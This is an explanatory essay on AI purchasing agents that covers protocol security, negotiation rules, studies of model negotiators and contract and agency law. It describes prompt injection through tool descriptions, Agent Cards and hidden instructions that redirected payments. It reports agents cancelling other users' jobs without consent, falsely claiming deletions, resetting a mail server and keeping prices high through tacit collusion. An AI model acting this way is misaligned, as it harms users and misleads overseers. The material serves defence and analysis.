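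Connecting to strangers also exposes an agent to attack. The common format lets a buyer reach 40 sellers with one piece of software, and an attacker can reach them the same way. Attackers can also put prompt injections in a tool description or an Agent Card, because the agent's model reads both. MCP requires clients to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but a model may still act on the description.

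Some attacks use ordinary features of the protocol. In A2A, a caller can give a web address for receiving updates about a task. A hostile caller could give an address inside the seller's network, so that the seller's software sends a request to a machine that outsiders cannot reach. The A2A specification recommends blocking such addresses. It also warns that passing credentials along a chain of agents can expose them to every agent in between.

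MCP's July 2026 version created a similar risk when it removed sessions, which had let a server keep track of a caller between requests. A server that needs to track a half-finished order now gives the client a reference to send back later. Akamai, a security company, warns that attackers may be able to exploit easily guessed references, so the server has to check every time that the caller is entitled to use the reference it sends.

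Agents can also draw one another into an attack, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. On the open web, a hijacked sub-agent could pass malicious instructions to the purchasing agent inside an ordinary price quote without breaking the protocol.

The pump firm can reduce this risk without giving up new suppliers. It could let the sub-agent read sellers' messages but give it no authority to buy. The purchasing agent could then accept quotes only on a fixed form with numbers for price, voltage, frequency and days allowed for returns. A number field cannot hold a hidden instruction, and the software would have sent back the report in step 6 because the voltage was missing.

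## How agents negotiate and commit to a deal

A fixed form can specify what a quote must contain, but not when the quote becomes a promise. That takes a negotiation protocol, a set of rules on who may speak when, what counts as an offer, when an offer binds, and how the talks end. Without one, the purchasing agent might write "$190 sounds good", and the seller might ship the pumps while the firm still hopes for a lower price. Researchers who let agents haggle freely have the same difficulty. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) relied on another model, GPT-4o, to read each exchange and decide whether the buyer had accepted.

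Even a clear agreement may not bind the agents that make it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a game in which two agents shared a supply of ten units of stone. Agent A proposed taking six and leaving four, and Agent B agreed. Agent A then ordered all ten. Their orders totaled 14, more than the supply, and both scored zero.

### Announcing a task and collecting bids

One of the oldest protocols for agents is Contract Net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that share the work of solving a problem, and demonstrated it with a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. A computer that needed a task done acted as the manager, and others bid to become its contractor. With the purchasing agent as manager, the pump order would go like this:

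1. **Announce.** The purchasing agent sends sellers a short description of the order, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each interested seller's agent replies with that information, such as price, voltage, frequency and return terms.
3. **Award.** The purchasing agent ranks the bids and notifies the winner. It may award the contract before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
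4. **Report.** The seller's agent reports progress and then the final result. The manager can also end the contract early, which ends any subcontracts too.

The announcement would have given the firm two chances to catch the wrong voltage, in the conditions for bidders and in the required contents of a bid. Neither would have helped if the sub-agent had written the announcement and left the voltage out again.

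Bids in Contract Net are binding. A contractor can have several bids open, so it may win more work than it can do at once. It then works through the contracts in the order they arrived. Smith considered letting contractors refuse an award but noted that this would take extra messages. In a sensor network, the result of a binding bid is a delay. The result is worse for a seller with 200 pumps in stock who wins two orders for 200, because one customer will not get the pumps on time.

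Smith's computers also worked for the same owner and had no reason to lie about what they could do. Buyers and sellers often do.

### Trading offers over one price

Contract Net suits a buyer who wants to compare sellers. Two agents haggling over a single price usually use the alternating-offers protocol. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or ends the negotiation. A counter-offer replaces the previous offer, so only one offer is open at a time. SCML (2026), a competition for negotiating software, uses this protocol for agents that bargain with people.

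Suppose the firm will pay at most $200 a pump and the seller will accept no less than $170. The two sides then have a gain of $30 per pump to divide, or $6,000 for the whole order.

| Price per pump | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $171 | $5,800 | $200 |
| $185 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $190 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $199 | $200 | $5,800 |

These figures assume that a pump is worth $200 to the firm, but a 120-volt pump that the firm can't use or return is worth only its resale price. The firm may therefore have lost most of its $38,000, even though its agent negotiated $5 off the opening price of $195.

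The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how the split can depend on patience. Suppose that after each round of delay, the gains are worth only a fraction δ_b of their previous value to the buyer and δ_s to the seller. Both sides know all the numbers, and the buyer makes the first offer. The buyer offers the seller exactly what the seller could get by waiting, and the seller accepts. The buyer's share of the gains is then

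(1 − δ_s) / (1 − δ_b δ_s)

If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for the buyer and 5% for the seller, the buyer gets 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, of the $6,000. This is roughly $2,070, at a price of $189.66. If the percentages are swapped, the buyer gets 69% and the price falls to $179.31.

Rubinstein's model assumes that bargainers know each other's limits, but real bargainers usually don't, so one side can profit from learning the other's limit. If the sub-agent had asked for "200 pumps, up to $200 each", the seller's agent would have had no reason to open at $195. It could have asked for $199 and refused to go lower, cutting the firm's gain from $2,000 to $200.

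Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised the price above the list price, and the buyer agents paid it. A signed mandate can also reveal the buyer's limit. The firm's mandate allows "at most $40,000 in total" for 200 pumps, so any seller who can read it can work out the limit. A payment service could instead keep the limit private and confirm only that the agreed price falls within it.

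### Paying to back out

When agents agree within seconds, it is dangerous to bind them to a deal they can't leave, but the deal is worth little if they can leave for free. In the 1990s the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed contracts that either side can leave by paying a penalty set in advance.

Suppose the seller has agreed to $190, and another buyer then offers $215. Switching would raise the seller's gain from $4,000 to $9,000. With a $3,000 penalty, both sides of the original deal would be better off, because the seller would still keep $6,000 and the pump firm would receive $3,000 instead of the $2,000 it had expected to gain. With a penalty of only $500, the seller would switch for an offer of $193, and the firm would be left with $500. The penalty should therefore at least match what the other side stands to lose.

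A withdrawal penalty could also have limited the pump firm's loss. If someone had noticed the voltage problem before the pumps shipped, the firm could have withdrawn by paying the seller's full gain of $4,000 and saved the other $34,000.

Penalties for leaving a deal create new problems. If both sides want to leave, each may wait for the other to go first and pay. Someone also has to be able to collect the money, which may require escrow when the parties are strangers.

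### Rules that remove the gain from lying

A deal is individually rational for a party if it leaves that party at least as well off as it would be without one. For the pumps, the buyer needs a price of at most $200 and the seller needs at least $170. Software can check this before an agent commits.

It is harder to stop agents from lying about their limits. In ordinary haggling, the purchasing agent gains by claiming it cannot pay more than $180, and the seller's agent by claiming it cannot accept less than $195. If both stick to their claims, the deal falls through and they lose the $6,000. A protocol resists strategic lying if each party does best by telling the truth, whatever the others do.

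In a second-price auction, no bidder can do better by lying about its limit. When sellers compete for a buyer, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose three sellers would accept no less than $170, $182 and $188 a pump. If all bid truthfully, the first seller wins and receives $182 a pump, a gain of $12. It would still receive $182 if it bid $180, because the payment depends on someone else's bid, and it would lose the sale if it bid $185. If the second seller bid $165 to win, it would receive $170 for pumps it values at $182. If the winner instead received its own bid, the first seller would want to guess the others' limits and bid $181.

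The auction works only if the sellers trust whoever runs it. A dishonest buyer could invent a bid of $171 and save $11 a pump. Sellers can cheat too. If the second seller agrees to stay out, the price rises to $188. The auction compares only prices, so the buyer has to exclude the 120-volt pumps first.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol can guarantee that every worthwhile deal between one buyer and one seller happens without making someone worse off or bringing in outside money. This holds when each side's price limit is private and a deal may or may not be possible. Some good deals between two strangers' agents will therefore fail even if both agents are excellent.

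### When one side has the stronger model

Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate prices for 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, with five different budgets for each. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing. Weaker buyers paid a DeepSeek-R1 seller 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer. Weaker sellers fared worse, receiving 7–14% less when DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer. On a $38,000 order, 14% is $5,320, which is more than the pump seller's total gain.

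Developers have since replaced all nine models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and o3, but stronger models have also had an advantage in newer tests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other runs, the researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12.

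The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. User complaints are therefore a poor way to discover that an agent bargains badly.

However, a more capable model does not always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. The agents took turns making offers on a supply contract, and only the buyer had full information about demand. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. On the pump order, those shares would mean prices of $188, $185 and $179. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against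 other companies' models, keeping 27% of the gains.

The instructions mattered even more. The level of patience that the researchers assigned to the agents explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design produced, which fits Rubinstein's result. A firm could therefore get a better price by telling its agent that the firm can wait, even when it is in a hurry.

*LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and reports that better models did not negotiate more effectively. The models tended to fix on extreme prices regardless of their bargaining position. Liang and Xu's results suggest that a model's capability matters more for avoiding bad deals than for winning a larger share. However, they gave their agents the payoff formulas, which a real buyer would have to work out.

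Tone can also affect whether agents reach a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, including over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but did better overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made but ended more talks without one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less if the other side has few alternatives. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

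### Overspending, manipulation and the first offer

Some agents agree to deals they were told to refuse. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with 2–3% for GPT-4.1 and o3. Liang and Xu found a similar pattern in newer models. The least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for the weaker models, but these checks need so little computation that they seem worth using for the others too.

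A spending limit does not stop an agent from overpaying within it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with the tightest budgets. The pump firm could tell its agent to aim for $180 and let the payment system enforce the $200 limit.

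Counterparties can also manipulate an agent. The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, so it lost the overall prize. A firm that buys from a stranger only once may not care about such a rating.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors, and some businesses put false awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

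Every model in that study usually chose the first proposal it received, 60–100% of the time, rather than waiting for a better one. Even in a test where GPT-4.1 did relatively well, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%. A seller facing such buyers gains more from replying quickly than from improving its price. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

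Newer models have replaced these too, and they may be less likely to accept an early quote. To avoid relying on that, the pump firm could have its software hold every quote until the deadline and then show them all to the agent in random order. The firm would then lose Contract Net's option to award the contract early.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Pricing agents can achieve much the same result as colluding sellers without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers, each with a limit of $170, set a price every day and compete for orders totalling 200 pumps. If both charge $199, they split the orders equally and each gains $2,900 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $198 gets all the orders and gains $5,600. But if the other seller's agent responds the next day with $171, and the first seller's agent matches it, each seller gains only $100. After two days, the seller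 that cut its price has gained $5,700, compared with $5,800 if it had stayed at $199, and it falls further behind with each additional day of low prices. An agent that tries different prices and repeats whatever pays best can therefore learn to stay at $199 without being told to.

In simulations in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also kept prices high, and that small changes in the agents' instructions affected how high the prices were. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the incentive to keep prices high comes from the market, so it remains when models improve.

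Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies, which makes this behaviour hard to prosecute. Buyers can partly protect themselves, because a seller's agent can only respond to a price cut it can see. The pump firm should therefore ask for private quotes and not publish the winning price.

### When every user has their own agent

In many dealings, several users share something and could all do fairly well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios of this kind. The users were researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, or groups arranging a meal or a trip. In each scenario, the study compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user.

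| Results for Claude Opus 5 | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

With meals and trips, the single agent respected a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

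The causes differed by task. In the computing task, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message only 47–67% of the time when it committed. This resembles the hasty acceptance in the Microsoft study, though here the way the software delivered messages was partly at fault.

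Fairly simple changes helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings and blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With this rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a single agent, but each setting needed a different fix.

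The drawback of using a single agent is that it needs everyone's private information. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) proposes a neutral model that learns both sides' interests in a short conversation and applies them. For the pumps, the model would know both the $200 and $170 limits and could go straight to a price of $185. But neither company should reveal its limit unless it trusts whoever runs the model, and the purchasing agent and the seller's agent have not dealt with each other before.

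### Who sets the rules

The operator of a closed network can make most of these remedies compulsory. In the Microsoft market, agents could chat freely, but a business made an offer only by sending a structured proposal, and a customer accepted only by sending a payment that named that proposal. This meant nobody had to decide whether a message like "sounds good" was an acceptance. An operator can also hold bids until a deadline, set withdrawal penalties and cancel deals made in obvious error, as exchanges do with some trades. Because it sees every bid, it can look for sellers whose prices rise together or who keep taking turns to win. However, an operator that earns a fee on each sale has less reason to cancel a bad one.

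On an open network, the rules are whatever the two agents accept. This worked well for the Project Deal agents, which closed all their deals in ordinary language without a set protocol, but they were acting for colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. The pump firm could propose rules in its first message: only a signed order form counts as acceptance, offers lapse at noon, and either side may cancel before shipping for $4,000. A seller's agent might reject these terms, or agree to them and then ignore them. An open network has nobody who can void the order or who sees enough quotes to notice collusion. The firm can at least control its own side with software that checks each order before the agent can send it and blocks any that exceed $200 a pump or have the wrong voltage or return terms.

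## When an agent's deal binds its principal

If nothing blocks the agent's order, the seller will ship 200 pumps built for 120 volts and bill the firm $38,000. In most legal systems, the firm cannot escape the contract merely by showing that none of its employees agreed to buy 120-volt pumps, because a contract made by software counts as made by the person who uses the software. The firm needs another argument, such as that the agent lacked authority or that the contract rests on a mistake.

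### Software as its user's tool

Software cannot own pumps or owe $38,000, so a contract exists only if a person made it. Courts also judge agreement mainly by what people outwardly do. A firm that sets up a machine to accept orders shows that it is willing to be bound by them, even if nobody there knows about a particular order.

Two older English cases, discussed in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), apply this idea to simpler machines. In a 1971 car park case, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued for them automatically, even while they didn't know about them.

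The rule is also practical, because if the firm could disown its agent's deals, it would keep the pumps when prices rose and refuse them when prices fell. The firm chose the agent and can restrict it, while the seller usually cannot see the agent's instructions.

### The texts on electronic contracts

| Text | Main rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 14, US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms | Other contract law determines the terms |
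| US E-SIGN Act (2000) | A contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" | When an action is attributable |
| Article 12, UN Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | A contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed each automated action or the result | Whose contract it is, and what happens if the software errs |
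| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | As in Article 12, and an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose | Who is liable for harm; the law of agency |

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Its drafters had in mind programs that work within preset limits, but in their official comment they anticipated programs that act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The Convention covers contracts between businesses in different countries. Lambert, in *The U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting*, traces it partly to the American act and to a 1996 UN model law, which helps explain why the two sets of rules are so similar.

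The firm cannot escape the pump contract just because no employee reviewed it, but the word "solely" in these texts leaves it free to argue mistake, fraud or lack of authority. Section 10 of the American act lets an individual cancel after a slip, such as typing 200 instead of 20, if the other side's program gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This rule does not help a firm whose own agent made the error.

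### Unexpected actions under the 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, writes model laws that countries can copy into their own legislation. The guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. The Model Law covers both systems that always give the same output for the same input and systems that do not, including most agents built on language models.

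Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action it was. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. To identify this person, the guide suggests looking at, among other things, who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the pump example, most of these factors point to the firm, although its provider controls some of the settings. A surprising result does not change whose action it was, and the firm keeps any claim it has against the provider.

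Article 8 deals with surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the seller may not rely on the agent's action if two conditions hold:

- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

If the agent orders 20,000 pumps from a seller that has only sold the firm 50 at a time, both conditions probably hold. The article also covers programming errors and outside interference, so it could apply if someone hijacked the agent with a prompt injection.

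The order for 200 pumps is harder. Tests have shown that agents often mishandle instructions, so the seller could argue that a sensible buyer should expect a dropped requirement. On that reasoning, Article 8 protects a firm less as its agent's weaknesses become better known. Under the guide, however, an action may count as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or wanted fundamentally different terms, had it known. That would help the firm, since it has no use for 120-volt pumps.

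Article 8 is optional because some of those who worked on the Model Law thought existing contract law was enough and that a special rule could interfere with it. No country seems to have enacted any part of the Model Law yet. The September 1 status table from UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of 11 model laws, but not this one. The 1996 model law on electronic commerce has reached more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, but that took years. A new Commonwealth model law is meant to help members adopt the more recent UNCITRAL texts, including the one on automated contracting.

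### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine v B2C2 is the leading case on what happens when programs make an absurd deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program placed most of the orders on the market. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, which left the market with few orders.

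B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program on the exchange. The program's designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it could keep running when there were too few orders to calculate a price. On April 19, the exchange's software flagged two other customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

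The programs made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's user agreement that made filled orders "irreversible".

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake because the two customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. Under Singapore's common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of it. Equity, a separate branch of law, lets a court set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

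Neither program had knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake. The test covered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was made. The majority found no such knowledge, and Quoine lost the contract claim. The court did not decide the damages, which the trial judge had left for later.

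The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that Quoine should have been able to reverse them.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to the pumps. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the judges looked at the programmer because such a program stays within the parameters its programmer sets. No programmer chose the purchasing agent's offer of $190, and the agent might make a different offer if it ran again. A court could instead consider what the people who configured and supervised the agent knew. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the matter to judges.

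Mance's approach seems better suited to language models, because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular offer. But it also makes contracts less certain, since a deal could be undone based on what a person would have thought on seeing it later.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

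In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

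The tribunal in this case awarded damages for careless misinformation. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract to give a refund, so the case does not prove that companies are bound by what their AI agrees to, though it is often cited as proof. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a deal negotiated by an AI agent binds the agent's principal. Some disputes never arise because the business accepts the loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, which the owner honoured.

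### Authority and duties when the agent is human

Courts have far more experience with human agents than with AI agents. Suppose the firm sends an employee to buy the pumps and tells her they must be 230-volt and returnable. Three rules determine whether her purchase binds the firm.

**Actual authority** covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. The employee may agree on a delivery date without asking, because that is part of buying pumps, but she has no actual authority to buy 120-volt ones.

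**Apparent authority** can bind the firm anyway. It exists if the seller reasonably believes that the employee may make the deal, and the belief comes from something the firm said or did. The firm could create it by giving her the title "head of purchasing" or by paying for similar orders in the past. Her own assurance that she may buy any pump she likes does not create it.

**Ratification** is approval after the fact. If the firm learns that the pumps are 120-volt and uses or resells them anyway, it may have ratified a purchase it could have refused.

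The employee also owes the firm duties of loyalty and care. She must put its interests first, take no secret commission from the seller, and show the skill and diligence normal for people in her job. If she buys without any authority, the firm is not bound, and she will usually owe the seller compensation herself. Software cannot pay compensation, so a court that releases the firm from its software agent's deal may leave the seller with nobody to claim from. This is an argument for interpreting apparent authority generously.

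### Does agency law fit AI?

The American *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent. An AI agent can produce the words "I agree", but it cannot consent in the legal sense or owe anyone a duty. Scholars disagree about how much of agency law can still apply to AI agents.

Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong. He borrows the example of a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, whether it must report back, and whether it may hand part of the work to another agent. Centuries of disputes between people have produced principles for answering such questions, and a designer can use them whether or not the agent can consent. But these principles do not give the user anyone to sue, and Kolt himself argues that new legal and technical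 infrastructure is needed.

Desai and Riedl avoid the consent problem more deliberately. They argue against applying agency law directly to software and instead use it to specify which harms to avoid. Much of the control then comes from ordinary engineering, since an agent can act on an outside service only in ways the service's interface allows. They find that computer science has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty, and want developers to train agents to be loyal. This could prevent many losses, but it would not create a legal duty. If an agent trained this way still picks the more expensive offer, the user has no remedy unless a company has promised one.

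Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on those companies. Developers have persistent and mostly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user, and Lee argues that agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with them. She would adapt agency law's tools rather than abandon them. The consent problem is less serious here, because a developer is a legal person that can make promises and owe duties. It is harder to decide how far those duties should go. A developer has only partial influence over the agent, and treating it as a full principal would bind it to the user's purchases, such as an order for 200 pumps.

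Cheong and colleagues are the most sceptical. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains the model, the company that runs it, the application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The user often has no contract with most of them. AI agents also lack abilities that an agent's legal duties require. In one experiment they cite, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, although they were still in its working context. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Complete loyalty could also be dangerous, because an agent that served only its user would ignore the provider's safety limits.

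These objections are strong against the duties of loyalty and care but much weaker against apparent authority, which depends on what the firm did and what the seller reasonably believed, not on the agent's consent. Actual authority is harder to apply because it refers to the agent's beliefs, but a court could examine the firm's instructions instead. It therefore seems sensible to keep the rules on authority and assign the duties of loyalty and care to someone other than the agent.

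### Who could owe the duties instead

| Candidate | Why it could owe them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | It shapes the agent's behaviour and can promise loyalty or care by contract; a statute could also require it | Its terms of service may exclude most duties and cap compensation |
| A company hired to act for the user | It is the legal agent, and the AI is its tool | There is no such company if the firm runs its own agent |
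| The sub-agent's operator | It accepted part of the task | It may have no contract with the firm |
| The employee in charge | She already owes the firm loyalty and care | She cannot watch every decision, or afford the loss |

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, argues that the service provider is the only plausible legal agent. It imagines a literary agency called LitAI whose software pitches books to publishers. The author hires LitAI, so LitAI should answer for everything the software does. The software cannot be LitAI's sub-agent in the legal sense, because a sub-agent must be personally liable and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. A traveller who books through an airline's own AI agent is the counterparty and should not expect loyalty from the agent.

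This works well when someone sells the service of acting for others. The pump firm, however, bought software and runs it itself, so a court would probably not treat the provider as the firm's buyer. A statute could fill the gap. Cheong and colleagues point to the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which places duties on advisory firms and coordinates the roles of the others involved.

A duty of loyalty would be easier to impose on providers. A rule against undisclosed payments from sellers is clear, and an auditor could check a provider's accounts for such payments. A duty of care would be harder to enforce while agents have no accepted standard of care.

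### Is the firm bound to buy the pumps?

The seller's agent quoted 120-volt, non-returnable pumps, and the firm's agent ordered 200 of them at $190 without mentioning voltage or returns. Whether the order binds the firm depends largely on what the seller could see.

| What the seller received from the firm | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A credential stating that the agent may buy pumps until Friday | The firm is bound |
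| The credential and a readable mandate requiring 230-volt, returnable pumps | The firm has a good case for refusing them |
| The credential and a link to the mandate, which the seller's software never opened | Uncertain |

If the seller saw only the credential, apparent authority is fairly clear, because the firm signed a statement that its agent could buy pumps and the agent bought pumps. The voltage requirement was a private instruction that the seller did not have to guess.

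A mistake defence would probably fail too. In *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The judges held that his mistake would excuse him only if the seller knew he thought he was being *promised* old oats, not merely that he thought the oats were old. Similarly, a seller who suspects that 120-volt pumps will not work in the firm's factory can generally stay silent, provided it has not misled the firm.

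A seller who knows from a readable mandate that the agent may buy only 230-volt pumps cannot reasonably believe that the agent may buy 120-volt ones, so the agent has no apparent authority to buy them. The mandate also makes voltage and returns part of what the firm is asking for. If the seller accepts the order knowing this, the firm can argue that the mistake concerned the terms themselves. A readable mandate would also make the two conditions of Article 8 easier to meet in a country that had enacted it.

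The seller can fairly reply that its agent told the firm's sub-agent that the pumps were 120-volt and non-returnable, and telling an agent something relevant to its task usually counts as telling the principal. Each side then had the other's terms on file, but neither side's software compared them. The outcome may depend on timing, because if the mandate arrived with the order at 10:24, after the quote at 10:12, the seller had the last chance to notice the conflict. A court might even find that the two sides never agreed on the same pumps.

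The outcome is less clear if the seller's software could have opened the mandate but did not. A human seller given a letter stating a buyer's limits is expected to read it. Courts have not settled whether the same applies to a file behind a link, or whether a seller "knows" what its agent has processed but no employee has seen. I expect the answer to depend on whether sellers in that trade normally check mandates, which few do today.

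The firm therefore has good reason to show sellers the voltage and return terms in its mandate while keeping the $40,000 limit private. Revealing the voltage and return terms has no downside and could save the firm the whole purchase price.

The firm also has to act quickly once the pumps arrive. If an employee reads "120 V" on the label and the firm then resells the pumps to recover some cash, a court may find that it has ratified the order. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so if an accounting agent automatically pays the invoice before anyone opens a box, the payment probably doesn't ratify the order. The seller could reply that the delivery note stated the voltage and the firm's software had read it.

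### Membership rules and deals between strangers

The operator of a closed network can settle most of these questions in its membership agreement before anyone trades. The agreement can make every order sent with a member's credential binding on that member, define which errors justify cancellation, and name the law and the court for disputes. Such terms take precedence over the Model Law. The Model Law's guide confirms that parties can agree on attribution through a platform's rules, and that rules for reversing erroneous trades remain effective.

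The rules have to be well drafted. Quoine warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but its user agreement made filled orders irreversible and listed no exceptions. The Singapore Court of Appeal found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel the 13 trades on its own. A clear exception in the agreement might have avoided nearly three years of litigation.

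Strangers dealing on the open web may not know which country's law applies. Singapore's courts can set aside a contract in equity for one side's mistake, but English courts seem to doubt that they can. A seller who should have noticed the firm's mistake, and behaved unconscionably, could therefore lose in Singapore and win in England. American courts generally take a broader view than either. They can release a buyer who was mistaken about a basic assumption if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, unless the buyer bore the risk of it.

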